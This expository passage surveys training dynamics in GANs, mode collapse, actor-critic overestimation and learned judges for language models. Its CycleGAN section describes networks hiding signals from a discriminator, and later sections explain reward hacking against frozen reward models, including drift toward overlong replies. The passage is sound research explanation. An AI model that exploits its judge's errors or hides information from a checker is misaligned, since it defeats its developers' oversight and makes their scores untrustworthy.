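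Negative momentum requires less computation. Momentum adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one. In ordinary training this fraction is usually positive because it speeds up progress in a consistent direction, but in a rotating system positive momentum carries the parameters outward. Gidel and colleagues found that the momentum values in papers on GANs had been falling over the years, and they studied negative values. For the xy game and larger versions of it, they proved that alternating steps converge if one component has a momentum of −0.5 and the other has none. Convergence is slow with small steps. In the xy game, 100 steps of size 0.1 reduce the distance to the equilibrium by only about a tenth. Simultaneous steps diverged at every momentum value they tried. On two collections of small images, GANs generally produced better samples when the discriminator had negative momentum.

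A third approach gives the components different learning rates. This doesn't help in the xy game, where Gidel and colleagues showed that only the product of the two rates affects whether training converges. It didn't help in the Dirac-GAN either. In the penalized game on xy − (g/2)y², by contrast, a fast maximizer stays close to its best response, y = x/g. The slope in x is then x/g, as if x were lowering the single loss x²/(2g). Without the penalty, the maximizer has no best response to stay close to, because its objective keeps improving as y grows.

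Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues (2020) found in *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* that unequal learning rates greatly sped up convergence when there was some inward pull. They simulated a zero-sum game between two components with two parameters each, weighting the rotational part 0.9 and the rest 0.1. Training converged fastest when one component's learning rate was about 28 times the other's.

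With three components, the order of updates matters even more. *Three-Player Game Training Dynamics* (Christofferson and Yanez, 2022) extended the xy game to a product of three parameters, with one component raising the product and two lowering it. In most runs, training settled at a point that was best for two components but not for the third. Training could reach the Nash equilibrium when the component raising the product updated first.

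### Rotation in real GANs

Results from toy games might not carry over to networks with millions of parameters. In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), Berard, Gidel and colleagues looked for rotation in GANs trained on three datasets: 10,000 numbers drawn from two overlapping bell curves, the handwritten digits of MNIST, and the small color photographs of CIFAR-10. They used both the usual GAN loss and WGAN-GP. The networks ranged from a single hidden layer of 100 units for the bell curves to a modern image network for CIFAR-10.

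Berard and colleagues' first measurement, the path angle, requires only slopes. They drew a straight line through parameter space from the random starting point to the best-performing parameters found in training, which I'll call the endpoint, and continued it a little further. At points along the line, they computed the cosine of the angle between the line and the game's slopes. If training pulls the parameters straight to the endpoint, the cosine switches sign abruptly there. If training circles the endpoint, the slopes are at right angles to the line over most of its length, so the cosine is near zero except for a bump close to the endpoint. They also computed the largest eigenvalues of the game Jacobian at the endpoint.

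Every GAN that Berard and colleagues trained showed the bump, and the eigenvalues had large imaginary parts. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the path angle combined a bump with a change of sign, indicating that the parameters were spiraling inward. With the usual loss, the eigenvalues clustered near the imaginary axis. WGAN-GP's eigenvalues were further to the right, which means a stronger inward pull, and Berard and colleagues suggest that this may explain its slightly better performance. These measurements show that real GANs rotate near good solutions, but not how much of the difficulty of training them is due to rotation.

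Berard and colleagues then asked whether the endpoints were local Nash equilibria. They computed the curvature of each network's loss with the other network frozen. The generator was always at a saddle point of its own loss rather than a minimum, so it could have lowered its loss by moving in certain directions while the discriminator stayed fixed. With the usual loss on CIFAR-10, the discriminator was at a saddle point as well. The generators still produced good images by the standard measures, and most of the endpoints were stable under joint training.

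Training can settle at a point that is not a Nash equilibrium, as a game with two parameters shows. Suppose component 1 adjusts x to lower −x²/2 + 2xy, and component 2 adjusts y to lower y² − 2xy. At (0, 0) with y frozen, component 1 can lower its loss by moving x in either direction. If y also trains, it moves toward x, and the term 2xy then pushes x back toward zero. The Jacobian of the two gradients has eigenvalues of about 0.5 ± 1.3i, so gradient descent with small steps spirals in to (0, 0).

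Chasnov and colleagues proved that in a potential game, which includes training on a shared loss, every point that attracts training from all nearby settings is a local Nash equilibrium, meaning no component can lower its own loss by making a small change on its own. In a zero-sum game, stable points need not be equilibria. So if training has settled at a stable point and one component could still lower its own loss with the others frozen, the components are not all following a single loss. This test assumes that training takes small steps along exact gradients and that the experimenter knows each component's loss, but nobody knows what loss to check for a hypothetical selfish subnetwork.

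Some of the endpoints in the study were not even stable, yet those GANs performed about as well as the others. Evidently, a GAN can be useful without converging by any of the theoretical definitions.

A more recent measurement is weaker evidence than it first appears. In *Limited Memory LRSGA Optimizer to Competitive Optimization*, Foglia, Pisani and Colao (2025) developed a version of symplectic gradient adjustment that needs less memory, and compared it on MNIST with Adam, the most common training method for neural networks. They recorded the parameters of both networks during training, compressed the records to 40 dimensions and fitted a matrix to predict each record from the one before. Small deviations grow if the largest eigenvalue of this matrix has a magnitude above 1. The magnitude was 2.81 for Adam, and 1.12 and 1.14 for two versions of the new method.

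Those figures come from a learning rate of 0.15, which is the best rate for the new method but 150 times the best rate for Adam, so Adam's instability is unsurprising. Foglia and colleagues describe the new method as nearly marginally stable, but by their own criterion anything above 1.05 is unstable. The size of an eigenvalue also doesn't distinguish rotation from growth in a straight line. The new method produced better images than Adam when each used its own best settings. However, turning off the correction for rotation changed image quality only slightly, so the improvement probably had some other cause.

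## Generative adversarial networks and mode collapse

When a GAN's parameters circle instead of settling, its images can change too. In the clearest cases, the generator makes one kind of image for a while, then switches to another. Researchers call the kinds of output found in the training data modes, and a generator's failure to produce some of them mode collapse. For example, a generator trained on pictures of ten kinds of animals might produce only horses and frogs. The contest with the discriminator causes some of this failure, but some of it can happen without any opponent.

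### The minimax objective

Let G(z) be the image that the generator makes from a list of random numbers z, and D(x) the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an image x is real. Goodfellow and colleagues defined both objectives through a single value:

V = average of log D(x) over real images + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated images

Training adjusts D to raise V and G to lower it. A discriminator that classifies every image correctly with full confidence brings V to its maximum of 0. One that outputs 0.5 for every image gives a V of 2 log 0.5, or about −1.39.

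Suppose the generator is fixed, and an image has probability a in the real data and b in the generator's output. If the discriminator outputs y for that image, the image contributes a log y + b log(1 − y) to V. The slope in y is a/y − b/(1 − y), which is zero at y = a/(a + b). The optimal discriminator is therefore p_data/(p_data + p_gen), the share of such images that are real.

With this discriminator, V equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q is the average of log(p/q) over outputs drawn from p. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of the KL divergences from each distribution to the midpoint between them. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and log 2, about 0.69, if they do not overlap.

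Suppose half the real images show cats and half show dogs, and the generator produces perfect cats but no dogs. Every dog image the discriminator sees is real, so the optimal discriminator gives dogs a 1. It gives cats 0.5/(0.5 + 1) = 1/3. V is then about −0.95 and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.22. A generator that produced perfect cats and dogs equally often would lower V to −1.39, its minimum against an optimal discriminator.

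Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generator's distribution converges to the real one if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and training adjusts the generator's distribution directly. They noted that the proof doesn't apply to actual networks, where training adjusts parameters instead.

### A discriminator that wins too early

Early in training the generated images are poor, and the discriminator can reject them with near certainty. The generator learns only from the slope of its loss, and that slope can vanish when the discriminator is this accurate, so a better discriminator can make the generator learn more slowly.

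A discriminator usually computes a score s and converts it to a probability, D = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The slope of log(1 − D) with respect to s is −D. If the discriminator gives a fake a probability of 0.001, the generator receives a slope of size 0.001, so it hardly changes when it has the most to learn. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore trained the generator to raise log D(G(z)) instead of lowering log(1 − D(G(z))). The slope of log D is 1 − D, or 0.999 for the same fake. *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017) calls this the non-saturating loss and points out that the experiments published in 2014 already used it, so it has the better claim to be the standard GAN loss.

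The replacement loss doesn't help if the score is flat around the fakes, because then no small change to an image alters its score. The Jensen-Shannon divergence can also be flat. In the Dirac-GAN, where the real data are all at 0 and the generator always outputs θ, the two distributions don't overlap unless θ is 0. The divergence is therefore log 2 whether θ is 0.01 or 100, and its slope is zero, so it doesn't indicate which way to move θ.

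### How a generator collapses

Against any fixed discriminator, the generator does best by producing only the one image that the discriminator rates highest. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) describes every ordinary generator step as a partial collapse toward that image.

In the example of cats and dogs, if the generator makes only cats, the discriminator rates dogs 1 and cats 1/3, so the generator's best response is to make only dogs. The discriminator then sees real cats but no fake ones, so its ratings reverse, and the generator's best response is to switch back. A generator that made both equally often would get a rating of 0.5 for each and gain nothing by changing, but it never reaches that balance if it always switches to the best response to the latest discriminator. Metz and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors. Real generators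 change gradually, so whether the switching continues or dies down depends on how fast each network changes.

The order of optimization matters here. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* describes the solution as minimization over the generator in an outer loop and maximization over the discriminator in an inner one. The generator is fixed first, and its value is the highest V that any discriminator can then reach against it. In this order, dropping the dogs makes the generator's result worse, since adjusting the discriminator in response raises V from −1.39 to −0.95.

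If the discriminator commits first, its safest choice is to rate everything 0.5, which guarantees a V of −1.39. A generator that makes only cats then does exactly as well as a perfect one. The value of the game is the same in both orders, but only the first order penalizes collapse. (This equality assumes unlimited networks. With limited ones the two orders can have different values, and then the game has no Nash equilibrium, a possibility that *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (2020) examines.)

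In practice, the networks take turns, so training follows neither order. Each generator step treats the discriminator as fixed, as if it had moved first. Goodfellow and colleagues recommended one or more discriminator steps for each generator step, to keep the discriminator near its optimum. They warned that training the generator too much between discriminator updates leads to "the Helvetica scenario", where the generator maps too many values of z to the same image.

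### Anticipating the discriminator's reply

Metz and colleagues used a method called unrolling to bring training closer to the first order. Before each generator step, the program copies the discriminator and trains the copy for a few steps against the current generator. It then computes the generator's loss using the updated copy and backpropagates through those training steps, so the generator's gradient includes how a change in the generator would alter the discriminator's updates. The real discriminator then takes one ordinary step. Training the discriminator more often would not add this effect to the generator's gradient.

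The simplest test by Metz and colleagues used points in a plane, drawn from eight clusters spaced evenly around a circle of radius 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.02. An ordinary GAN put nearly all its output on one cluster at a time and kept moving around the ring without settling. With 10 unrolling steps, the generator soon spread its output over all eight clusters and stayed there. *Mode Regularized Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) reports the same wandering for a standard GAN on six clusters. Metz and colleagues also saw it on handwritten digits, where an unusual generator that drew each image column by column cycled through digit-like blobs.

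Another experiment supports the discriminator's delay as the cause. Including the discriminator's anticipated reply in the gradient made no difference when the discriminator stayed close to its optimum. When the generator took 5 steps for each discriminator step, training needed 5 unrolling steps to converge if the gradient included the reply and 10 if it did not.

Metz and colleagues also trained the generator against a group of five discriminators saved at different times. Training became less stable as the time between saves grew, and eventually the generated points left the plotted area. A discriminator's estimates are accurate only where it has had training examples, and a frozen one cannot correct its errors elsewhere. Metz and colleagues suggest that the generator exploited those errors and that newer discriminators overcorrected.

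### Counting the missing modes

Nobody can list all the modes in a dataset of photographs, so researchers built Stacked MNIST, whose modes are known. Each image has three random handwritten digits, one each in the red, green and blue channels, which gives 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 equally common combinations. Metz and colleagues generated 25,600 images from each trained GAN, used a classifier to read the digits, and counted the combinations that appeared at least once.

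| Discriminator's size relative to the generator | No unrolling | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 30.6 | 65.4 | 236.4 | 327.2 |
| One half | 628.0 | 523.6 | 732.0 | 817.4 |

These averages are uncertain (the standard error on the 628.0 is 140.9), so the apparent harm from a single unrolling step at half size may be chance. Doubling the discriminator's relative size helped more than unrolling for 10 steps did. Metz and colleagues had to use small networks to see any collapse, because reasonably sized ones produced all 1,000 combinations without unrolling.

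Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, devised a way to estimate how many distinct images a generator produces, even when nobody can list the dataset's modes. It uses the fact that duplicates become likely once a sample reaches roughly the square root of the number of possibilities. With 365 possible birthdays, for example, a group of 23 people has a better than even chance of including two who share one. Arora and Zhang generated a batch of images, had a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and checked those pairs by eye for near-duplicates. If a batch of s images contains a near-duplicate pair at least half the time, the generator produces roughly s² distinct images.

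For DCGAN, a widely used early design trained on celebrity faces, about 400 images were enough to find duplicates, which suggests that it could produce some 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the 200,000 or more in the training data. A design that also trains a network to recover z from an image needed 1,000 images, which suggests about a million distinct faces. On CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes of photograph, another GAN needed 500 images of airplanes but only 50 of cars or frogs. The duplicates did not closely match any training image, so the generators had lost variety without memorizing the data.

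The test can mislead if one image is far more common than the rest. A generator that produced a single face 10% of the time would soon repeat it, even if its other faces were all different. Arora and Zhang reply that such a generator would be faulty anyway. The test also fails on blurry images, because people can't judge which ones are duplicates.

In theory, a discriminator with n parameters can fail to distinguish the real data from a set of roughly n log n images. Arora and Zhang enlarged only the discriminator and found that the variety of generated images grew nearly in proportion to its size before leveling off. They call this a crude first test, but its result agrees with the stacked MNIST counts. If the discriminator is small, improving a collapsed generator may barely reduce the generator's loss, so training may not change the generator at all.

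### Lost variety within a mode

A generator can produce every mode and still be repetitive, for example by drawing all ten kinds of animal but always the same horse. *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (Lin, Huang and Liu, 2026) uses three measures to distinguish this failure from missing modes. Precision is the share of generated examples that look realistic. Recall and coverage both measure how much of the real data the generator reaches, but coverage is more sensitive to output bunched in a few places.

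In one experiment, the real data lay along an unbroken ring. An ordinary GAN had a recall of 0.754 and a coverage of 0.336. A penalty on the discriminator's slope raised recall to 0.948 but coverage only to 0.372, so the generator reached nearly the whole ring but concentrated on parts of it. Lin and colleagues then added a third network, trained to identify which z had produced each output. They trained the generator to lower the same identification loss, which is high if different values of z give similar outputs. Coverage rose to 0.851.

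The most common score for image generators, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), misses both failures. It uses an image classifier's features to compare the overall statistics of real and generated images, and lower is better. Esmaeilzadeh, Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues (2026), in *One Pass Is Not Enough*, argue that a few sharp, nearly identical images can get a better FID than output that covers the full range of the data. On CIFAR-10, StyleGAN-XL, a large GAN, has an FID of 1.86 and a recall of 0.467. EDM, a diffusion model that makes images by removing noise in many steps, has a slightly worse FID of 1.96 but a higher recall of 0.618.

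### Signals hidden from the discriminator

CycleGAN learns to translate between two kinds of image, such as aerial photographs and street maps, without matched pairs. One generator turns photographs into maps and another turns maps into photographs. Each has a discriminator that compares its output with real examples. The generators also share a reconstruction loss, which is low if a photograph translated into a map and back matches the original.

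Chu and colleagues (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found that the reconstructed photographs were nearly identical to the originals, down to details invisible in the maps. Perfect reconstruction should have been impossible, since a map doesn't record the color of a roof or the position of each tree. When the researchers amplified the contrast of the maps, a fine pattern appeared even in areas that had looked blank. The first generator was encoding the photograph in tiny variations between pixels, and the second was decoding it. Chu and colleagues observed this with nearly every photograph they tried, and on other datasets.

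The generators developed a code because every detail passed along lowered the reconstruction loss, which they shared. The code was faint because a visible pattern would have let the discriminator, whose loss opposed theirs, tell generated maps from real ones. A perfect discriminator would have detected the faint pattern too, because real maps don't contain it. This is exploitation in the sense used here, because the generators scored well on both losses by using an error of the discriminator, without learning the translation that the scores were meant to measure. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, links it to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for people to see but enough to greatly change a network's output.

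### Wasserstein and relativistic losses

The Wasserstein loss keeps the slope from vanishing. Its discriminator, usually called a critic, gives each image a score of any size instead of a probability. The critic is trained to widen the gap between the average scores of real and generated images, but the slope of its score with respect to the image can be at most 1. In the Dirac-GAN, the largest possible gap is |θ|, the generator's distance from the real data. The slope of |θ| has size 1 at any nonzero distance, so the generator still has a usable gradient when the critic is optimal.

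WGAN-GP, the usual way to enforce the limit, adds a penalty that pushes the critic's slope toward 1. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can prevent convergence. The critic keeps a slope even when the generator's output is perfect, and that slope pushes the generator away again. The zero-centered penalty that Mescheder and colleagues recommend avoids this. It is called R1 when applied to real images and R2 when applied to generated ones.

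A relativistic loss depends on the difference between the discriminator's score for a fake image and its score for a real image drawn at random. In an ordinary GAN, the discriminator judges each image alone, and one boundary may be enough to separate all the real images from all the fakes. The generator can then lower its loss by moving every fake just across the nearest part of that boundary, and Huang and colleagues identify this shortcut with mode collapse. The relativistic loss keeps a boundary near each real image, so crowding the fakes into one place no longer works. Earlier research had shown that the ordinary loss has a very large number of bad local minima, and that the relativistic loss has none that correspond to missing modes.

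Training may not reach a good minimum even when there are no bad ones. Huang and colleagues proved that the relativistic loss alone can fail to converge, for instance when the real data are concentrated near one point. They also proved that it converges with either R1 or R2 if training starts close enough to the equilibrium and takes small enough steps.

Their experiment on stacked MNIST shows that this proof does not guarantee stable training in practice. With R1 alone, training diverged early under both the ordinary and the relativistic loss. Huang and colleagues explain that training starts far from the equilibrium, where a penalty at real images does little to restrain the discriminator at generated images. With both penalties, training was stable under both losses, but the ordinary loss found 693 of the 1,000 modes while the relativistic loss found all of them, so stabilizing training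 and preventing mode collapse are separate problems.

Huang and colleagues combined the relativistic loss and both penalties with a modern image network and called the result R3GAN. Its FID was 2.75 on faces at 256 × 256 pixels, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2, and 1.96 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a large collection of varied photographs, it scored 2.09 at 64 × 64 pixels. EDM scored 2.23 there and runs its network 79 times per image, while R3GAN runs once. StyleGAN-XL scored better, at 1.52, but its discriminator contains a classifier trained on ImageNet, which gives it an advantage because FID is computed with such a classifier. R3GAN's recall on the same images was 0.59, slightly below the roughly 0.63 of many diffusion models. Lin and colleagues found that R3GAN still loses variety within modes on both of their synthetic datasets.

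### Adversarial losses in 2026

Diffusion models have replaced GANs as the basis of many text-to-image systems (Shirvani, 2026, *Image Generation Models*). In *Adversarial Flow Models*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) attribute the decline of GANs to unstable training and difficulty scaling. Diffusion models and the closely related flow-matching models are slow because they run a network many times per image. Versions compressed to one or a few runs tend to produce slightly blurred pictures, so many of the best of these image and video generators still use adversarial training, but only as a final refinement.

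*Adversarial Flow Models* proposes another reason GANs are unstable. The discriminator checks whether the generated images as a whole resemble real ones, but not which z becomes which image. Countless assignments are equally good, and the generator drifts among them during training. The paper adds a loss that keeps each output close to its own z, which in theory leaves only one best assignment. A standard transformer, the network design behind most language models, diverged under ordinary adversarial training but trained successfully with the added loss. Generating each image in a single pass, it reached an FID of 2.38 on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, and a deeper version reached 1.94.

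Engineers also use GANs to generate data other than images, and mode collapse occurs there too. In *Cluster Aggregated GAN (CAG)*, Guo, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2025) generated synthetic records of household appliances' power use. One existing GAN produced a single waveform for a water cooler regardless of its state, and another did the same for a refrigerator. Some researchers also use discriminators to provide rewards for training language models.

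### Collapse without an opponent

If networks with no opponent also collapse, then collapse isn't evidence of conflict. In *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models*, Brandon, Loureiro and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn random points into data by moving them along a learned flow. Each model had a single loss and no discriminator.

In Brandon and colleagues' first set of experiments, the loss was the KL divergence from the model's distribution to the data's. This is an average over the model's own outputs, so it penalizes unrealistic outputs directly but has no term for real examples that the model never produces. If a model generates only cats, a small change to one of them makes it a worse cat instead of a dog, so gradient descent can get stuck there. The experiments used a simple linear flow that moved one set of clusters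 to another, with the clusters chosen so that a perfect solution existed. Some random starts led to that solution, but others led to stable collapsed solutions, in which two starting clusters went to the same target and further training didn't fix the error.

Their second loss was flow matching, which trains the model to predict the direction in which each point should move. They found no stable collapse, but the model learned common modes first and rare ones much later. In a nonlinear network, the time needed to learn the rarest mode scaled as its share of the data raised to the power −0.72. A mode with 4% of the data therefore took about 2.7 times as long as one with 16%. If training stops early, the missing rare modes look like collapse. These results come from small models trained on artificial data, though Brandon and colleagues report similar delays on handwritten digits.

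Larger image generators without opponents can also lose variety. In the comparison by Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues, a one-step consistency model, a fast relative of diffusion models, had a recall of 0.419 on CIFAR-10, below StyleGAN-XL's 0.467. Their own generator, which also had no opponent, reached 0.773 because its loss pulls some generated image toward each training image. Variety seems to depend more on whether the loss penalizes missing examples than on whether the generator has an opponent.

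The objection is therefore correct about collapse itself, but opposition adds movement from mode to mode. With a single fixed loss and small enough steps, training can't return to a point it has left, so a collapsed model either stays as it is or gains the missing modes as the loss falls. On the ring of eight clusters, the generator kept losing clusters it had already learned because the discriminator's training kept changing the generator's loss. If the discriminator were frozen, the generator's loss would be fixed and the movement would stop, probably with all the generator's output at the point the discriminator rates highest.

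Such movement is evidence of opposition only in the GANs that show it, and many collapsed GANs may not. Arora and Zhang sampled generators after training, so we can't tell from their counts whether the missing faces had appeared earlier. The GAN that produced 693 modes on stacked MNIST had trained stably.

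## Learned judges and the networks trained to please them

A GAN's discriminator improves by rejecting the generator's images. Many other systems pair a network that produces something with a network that scores it, but they train the scoring network only to be accurate, so the two objectives diverge without being opposed. Even so, the network being scored can learn to exploit errors in the scores.

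### Actors and critics

In reinforcement learning, an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its return is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later rewards usually counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, so with γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps later adds 8.1 to the return. The actor chooses the actions, and the critic rates an action by predicting the return that will follow it.

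Critics usually learn partly from their own predictions. Suppose an action brings a reward of 1, and the critic rates the actor's next action at 20. With a discount factor of 0.9, training moves the rating of the earlier action toward 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19. This method, temporal difference learning, lets the critic learn before an episode ends, but an error in one rating spreads to the ratings of earlier actions.

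In some actor-critic methods, the rating is only a baseline. The program subtracts it from the return that followed the action, then makes the action more likely if the difference is positive and less likely if it is negative. Pfau and Vinyals point out that even a bad baseline leaves the average update correct. Suppose the actor chooses equally often between an action that earns 1 and an action that earns 0, and one parameter controls the choice through a logistic function. With a baseline of c, the average update to that parameter is (1 − c)/4 − (0 − c)/4, which is 1/4 for any c. A bad baseline only makes individual updates noisier.

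In other methods, backpropagation through the critic computes the gradient of the rating with respect to the action, and training uses it to adjust the actor's parameters toward actions with higher ratings. The reward influences the actor only through the critic, so the critic's errors can move those parameters in the wrong direction.

Here the actor's loss is minus the rating, and the critic's loss is the squared difference between the rating and its target. If training adjusted the critic to lower the actor's loss, it would raise every rating. The critic's own training raises the ratings of actions it has underestimated but lowers the ratings of those it has overestimated. The objectives are therefore divergent, agreeing in the first case and conflicting in the second. Poor performance by the actor doesn't in itself lower the critic's loss, which is zero whenever its predictions are right.

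### How choosing the best rating finds errors

Suppose ten actions all have a true value of 0, and the critic rates each with an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution. The ratings are right on average, but the actor picks the action with the highest rating, which is too high by about 1.54 on average. This happens even though nothing in the critic's training favored high ratings. The average error is 0.56 with two actions and 2.51 with a hundred, so it grows as the actor chooses among more actions.

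Temporal difference learning can multiply this bias. Suppose every state offers ten such actions, no action ever earns a reward, and the critic makes new, independent errors of the same size each time it learns new targets. If its ratings are too high by B on average, the next targets will be too high by γ(B + 1.54). The bias settles where these are equal, at B = 1.54γ/(1 − γ). That is about 14 for γ = 0.9 and about 152 for γ = 0.99, although every true value is 0. Real critics' errors are neither independent nor constant in size, so these figures only illustrate how a small bias can grow.

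### Overestimation in simulated robots

An actor that takes small gradient steps has a similar bias, even though it doesn't compare a list of actions. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger proved this in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) by comparing two small steps of equal size. The first, which the actor takes, follows the slope of the critic's ratings upward, and the second follows the slope of the true values upward. The first step leads to a rating at least as high as the second does, and to a true value no higher. So if the critic doesn't underestimate the result of the second step, its rating for the first is either correct or too high.

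Fujimoto and colleagues then measured the bias in DDPG, a leading method of the time in which the actor is trained to raise the critic's ratings. For two simulated robots, one learning to hop and one to walk, they averaged the critic's ratings over 10,000 states and compared the result with the average return from 1,000 runs of the current actor. The ratings were clearly too high for both robots.

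They also tested whether the critic's errors could cause trouble without the actor's search. Such systems normally compute the critic's targets from a target network, a copy of the critic that changes slowly. Without the target network, the critic's ratings of the hopping robot became more volatile, but they still converged if the actor was frozen. When the actor kept training on the ratings, they diverged, because the inaccurate critic made the actor worse and the actor's choices led the critic to larger overestimates.

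Their method, TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower of their ratings in the targets. In the ten-action example, suppose the actor chooses by critic A's ratings, and critic B's errors are independent of A's. Critic A overrates the chosen action by 1.54 on average, while critic B's rating of it averages 0. The lower of the two ratings averages about −0.05, a slight underestimate. Fujimoto and colleagues also tried using only the other critic's rating, but some overestimation remained. The critics learned from the same stored experience and from each other's ratings, so their errors weren't independent. Fujimoto and colleagues accepted some underestimation from using the lower rating because the actor avoids underrated actions, so those errors spread less.

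TD3 also updates the actor only once for every two critic updates, so that the critic's errors can shrink between actor updates. It adds noise to the actions used in the critic's targets, so that similar actions get similar ratings and the actor has fewer narrow peaks to exploit. Removing the twin-critic minimum cut the average return of a four-legged robot from 4,185 to 850, and that of the hopping robot from 3,305 to 1,837. A simulated cheetah did slightly better without it (9,793 against 9,533), so the harm from overestimation varies by task.

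*Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) addressed the opposite error, the underestimation that TD3 introduces. TD3 is still used, for example as the starting point for the methods in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

### Actors and critics that share layers

An actor and a baseline critic are often two outputs of one network. The shared layers are then trained on a weighted sum of the two losses, and a step that improves the critic can make the actor worse. Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Phasic Policy Gradient*, using 16 video games that the agent plays from images. The standard method did worse there with separate networks, because the actor could no longer use features learned for predicting the return.

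Their method keeps most of this benefit by training in phases. For 32 rounds, the actor and critic train in separate networks. Then the actor's network also learns to predict the return, with a penalty for changing its choice of actions. The method learned faster than the standard one in nearly every game. It did worse when the prediction phase came too often, probably because each one disturbed the actor.

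Cobbe and colleagues also tried a single network, blocking the critic's gradient from reaching the shared layers while the actor trained. It performed almost as well as two networks, so the improvement came mainly from keeping the gradients apart rather than from the extra parameters.

Noise is another source of interference. *DNA* (2022) reports that the actor's gradient estimates are much noisier than the critic's, and recommends much larger batches for the actor. It illustrates the problem with one network trained to fit both a sine curve and a cosine curve, with varying amounts of noise in the sine data. Such interference, like interference in other multi-task learning, doesn't show that one role in a network is exploiting the other.

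### When a critic becomes a discriminator

Pfau and Vinyals showed how this milder relationship can become the opposed one in GANs. In their construction, the actor's action sets every pixel of an image. The environment then shows the critic either that image or a real one, chosen at random, and gives a reward of 1 if the image is real. Predicting the reward is therefore the same task as telling real images from generated ones. The actor must not see the real image, because it could then copy that image. Its parameters also don't change in rounds where the critic is shown a real image.

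The actor can't affect the random choice, so every policy has a true value of 0.5. But the critic learns which features correlate with reward. If real images are brighter than generated ones, the critic rates bright images higher, and the actor makes its images brighter. This brings no extra reward, so the critic's training then lowers its rating of bright images. Any other gain the actor makes in the critic's ratings is also an error, which further training removes.

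In most reinforcement learning, an actor can also raise its ratings by earning more reward, and training does not make an accurate critic lower those ratings again. So the environment, as well as the losses, determines whether the two networks work against each other.

The shared structure led Pfau and Vinyals to compare remedies from the two fields. Freezing a network that had become too strong had helped in both. Replay buffers, which store past experience for further training, were standard for critics. But when Pfau and Vinyals stored old generated images to train a GAN's discriminator, they couldn't get correct output even for simple distributions.

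### Critics and reward models for language models

Developers of language models use learned judges in two ways. A reward model, usually trained on people's choices between pairs of replies, scores finished replies, and developers train the language model to raise that score. A critic predicts the score of an unfinished reply, and this prediction serves as a baseline.

*Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers now often leave out the critic because an accurate one is difficult and expensive to train. Popular methods such as GRPO have the model write several replies to each prompt and compare each score with the group's average. If one reply in four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the correct reply is 0.75 above average and the others are 0.25 below. Every word in a reply gets the same credit, including the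 correct early steps of a solution that later goes wrong.

Shan and colleagues propose a critic that writes out its reasoning before giving a rating. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with this critic averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.4% with a conventional critic and 50.2% with GRPO. Each round of training used about 2.1 times the resources of a round with a conventional critic.

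They also had the critics pick the best of several possible next steps in a solution. The conventional critic was right 60.4% of the time with two candidates and 20.4% with eight, where guessing would score 12.5%. The reasoning critic scored 71.1% and 33.2%. A critic this unreliable can still be useful as a baseline, since its errors don't change what the model trains toward on average. (This holds only if the updates use the full reward that followed. Many versions replace part of it with the critic's predictions, which lets in some of the errors.)

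A reward model doesn't have this protection. Developers usually freeze it before training the language model, which can then move toward replies that score well because of the reward model's errors. Researchers call this reward-model over-optimization, or more generally reward hacking. It is the same problem as in the ten-action example, but with an enormous number of possible replies. A common safeguard is a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model, which limits how far the language model can move but doesn't correct the reward model's errors.

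### A frozen judge and a live judge

Another safeguard is to keep training the judge on the model's latest replies. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2025) compared this with using a frozen judge. They studied distillation, in which a smaller student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, and the students were open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They could see the teacher's replies but not the probabilities behind them.

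Generative adversarial distillation adds a discriminator that starts as a copy of the student and gives each reply a score. The discriminator's loss is −log σ(d), where d is the teacher's score minus the student's for the same prompt, and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)). The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal and 0.13 if the teacher's is higher by 2. GRPO trains the student to raise the scores of its own replies, which increases the discriminator's loss, so the two objectives are opposed, unlike those of an ordinary actor and critic.

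In the frozen condition, the student first trained for one pass through the data by copying the teacher's replies. The researchers then froze the student and trained the discriminator on its output for two passes. Finally, they froze the discriminator and trained the student against it. In the live condition, the student and discriminator warmed up together for one pass and then trained against each other for two more.

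After about 300 steps, the student with the frozen judge began writing replies of up to 1,300 tokens (words or pieces of words), very different from the teacher's. The student with the live judge showed no such change. Ye and colleagues describe it as stable for thousands of steps, though their standard schedule has only about 2,400 steps, a third of which are warm-up.

One possible mechanism is a small difference in length. On the main test set, the teacher's replies averaged 329 tokens, while the largest student's replies averaged 319 after ordinary copying. A judge trained on such pairs could learn to score slightly longer replies higher. If frozen, it would keep doing so even after the student's replies had become far longer than the teacher's. A live judge would by then be training on long replies from the student and shorter ones from the teacher, so it would learn to score shorter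 replies higher.

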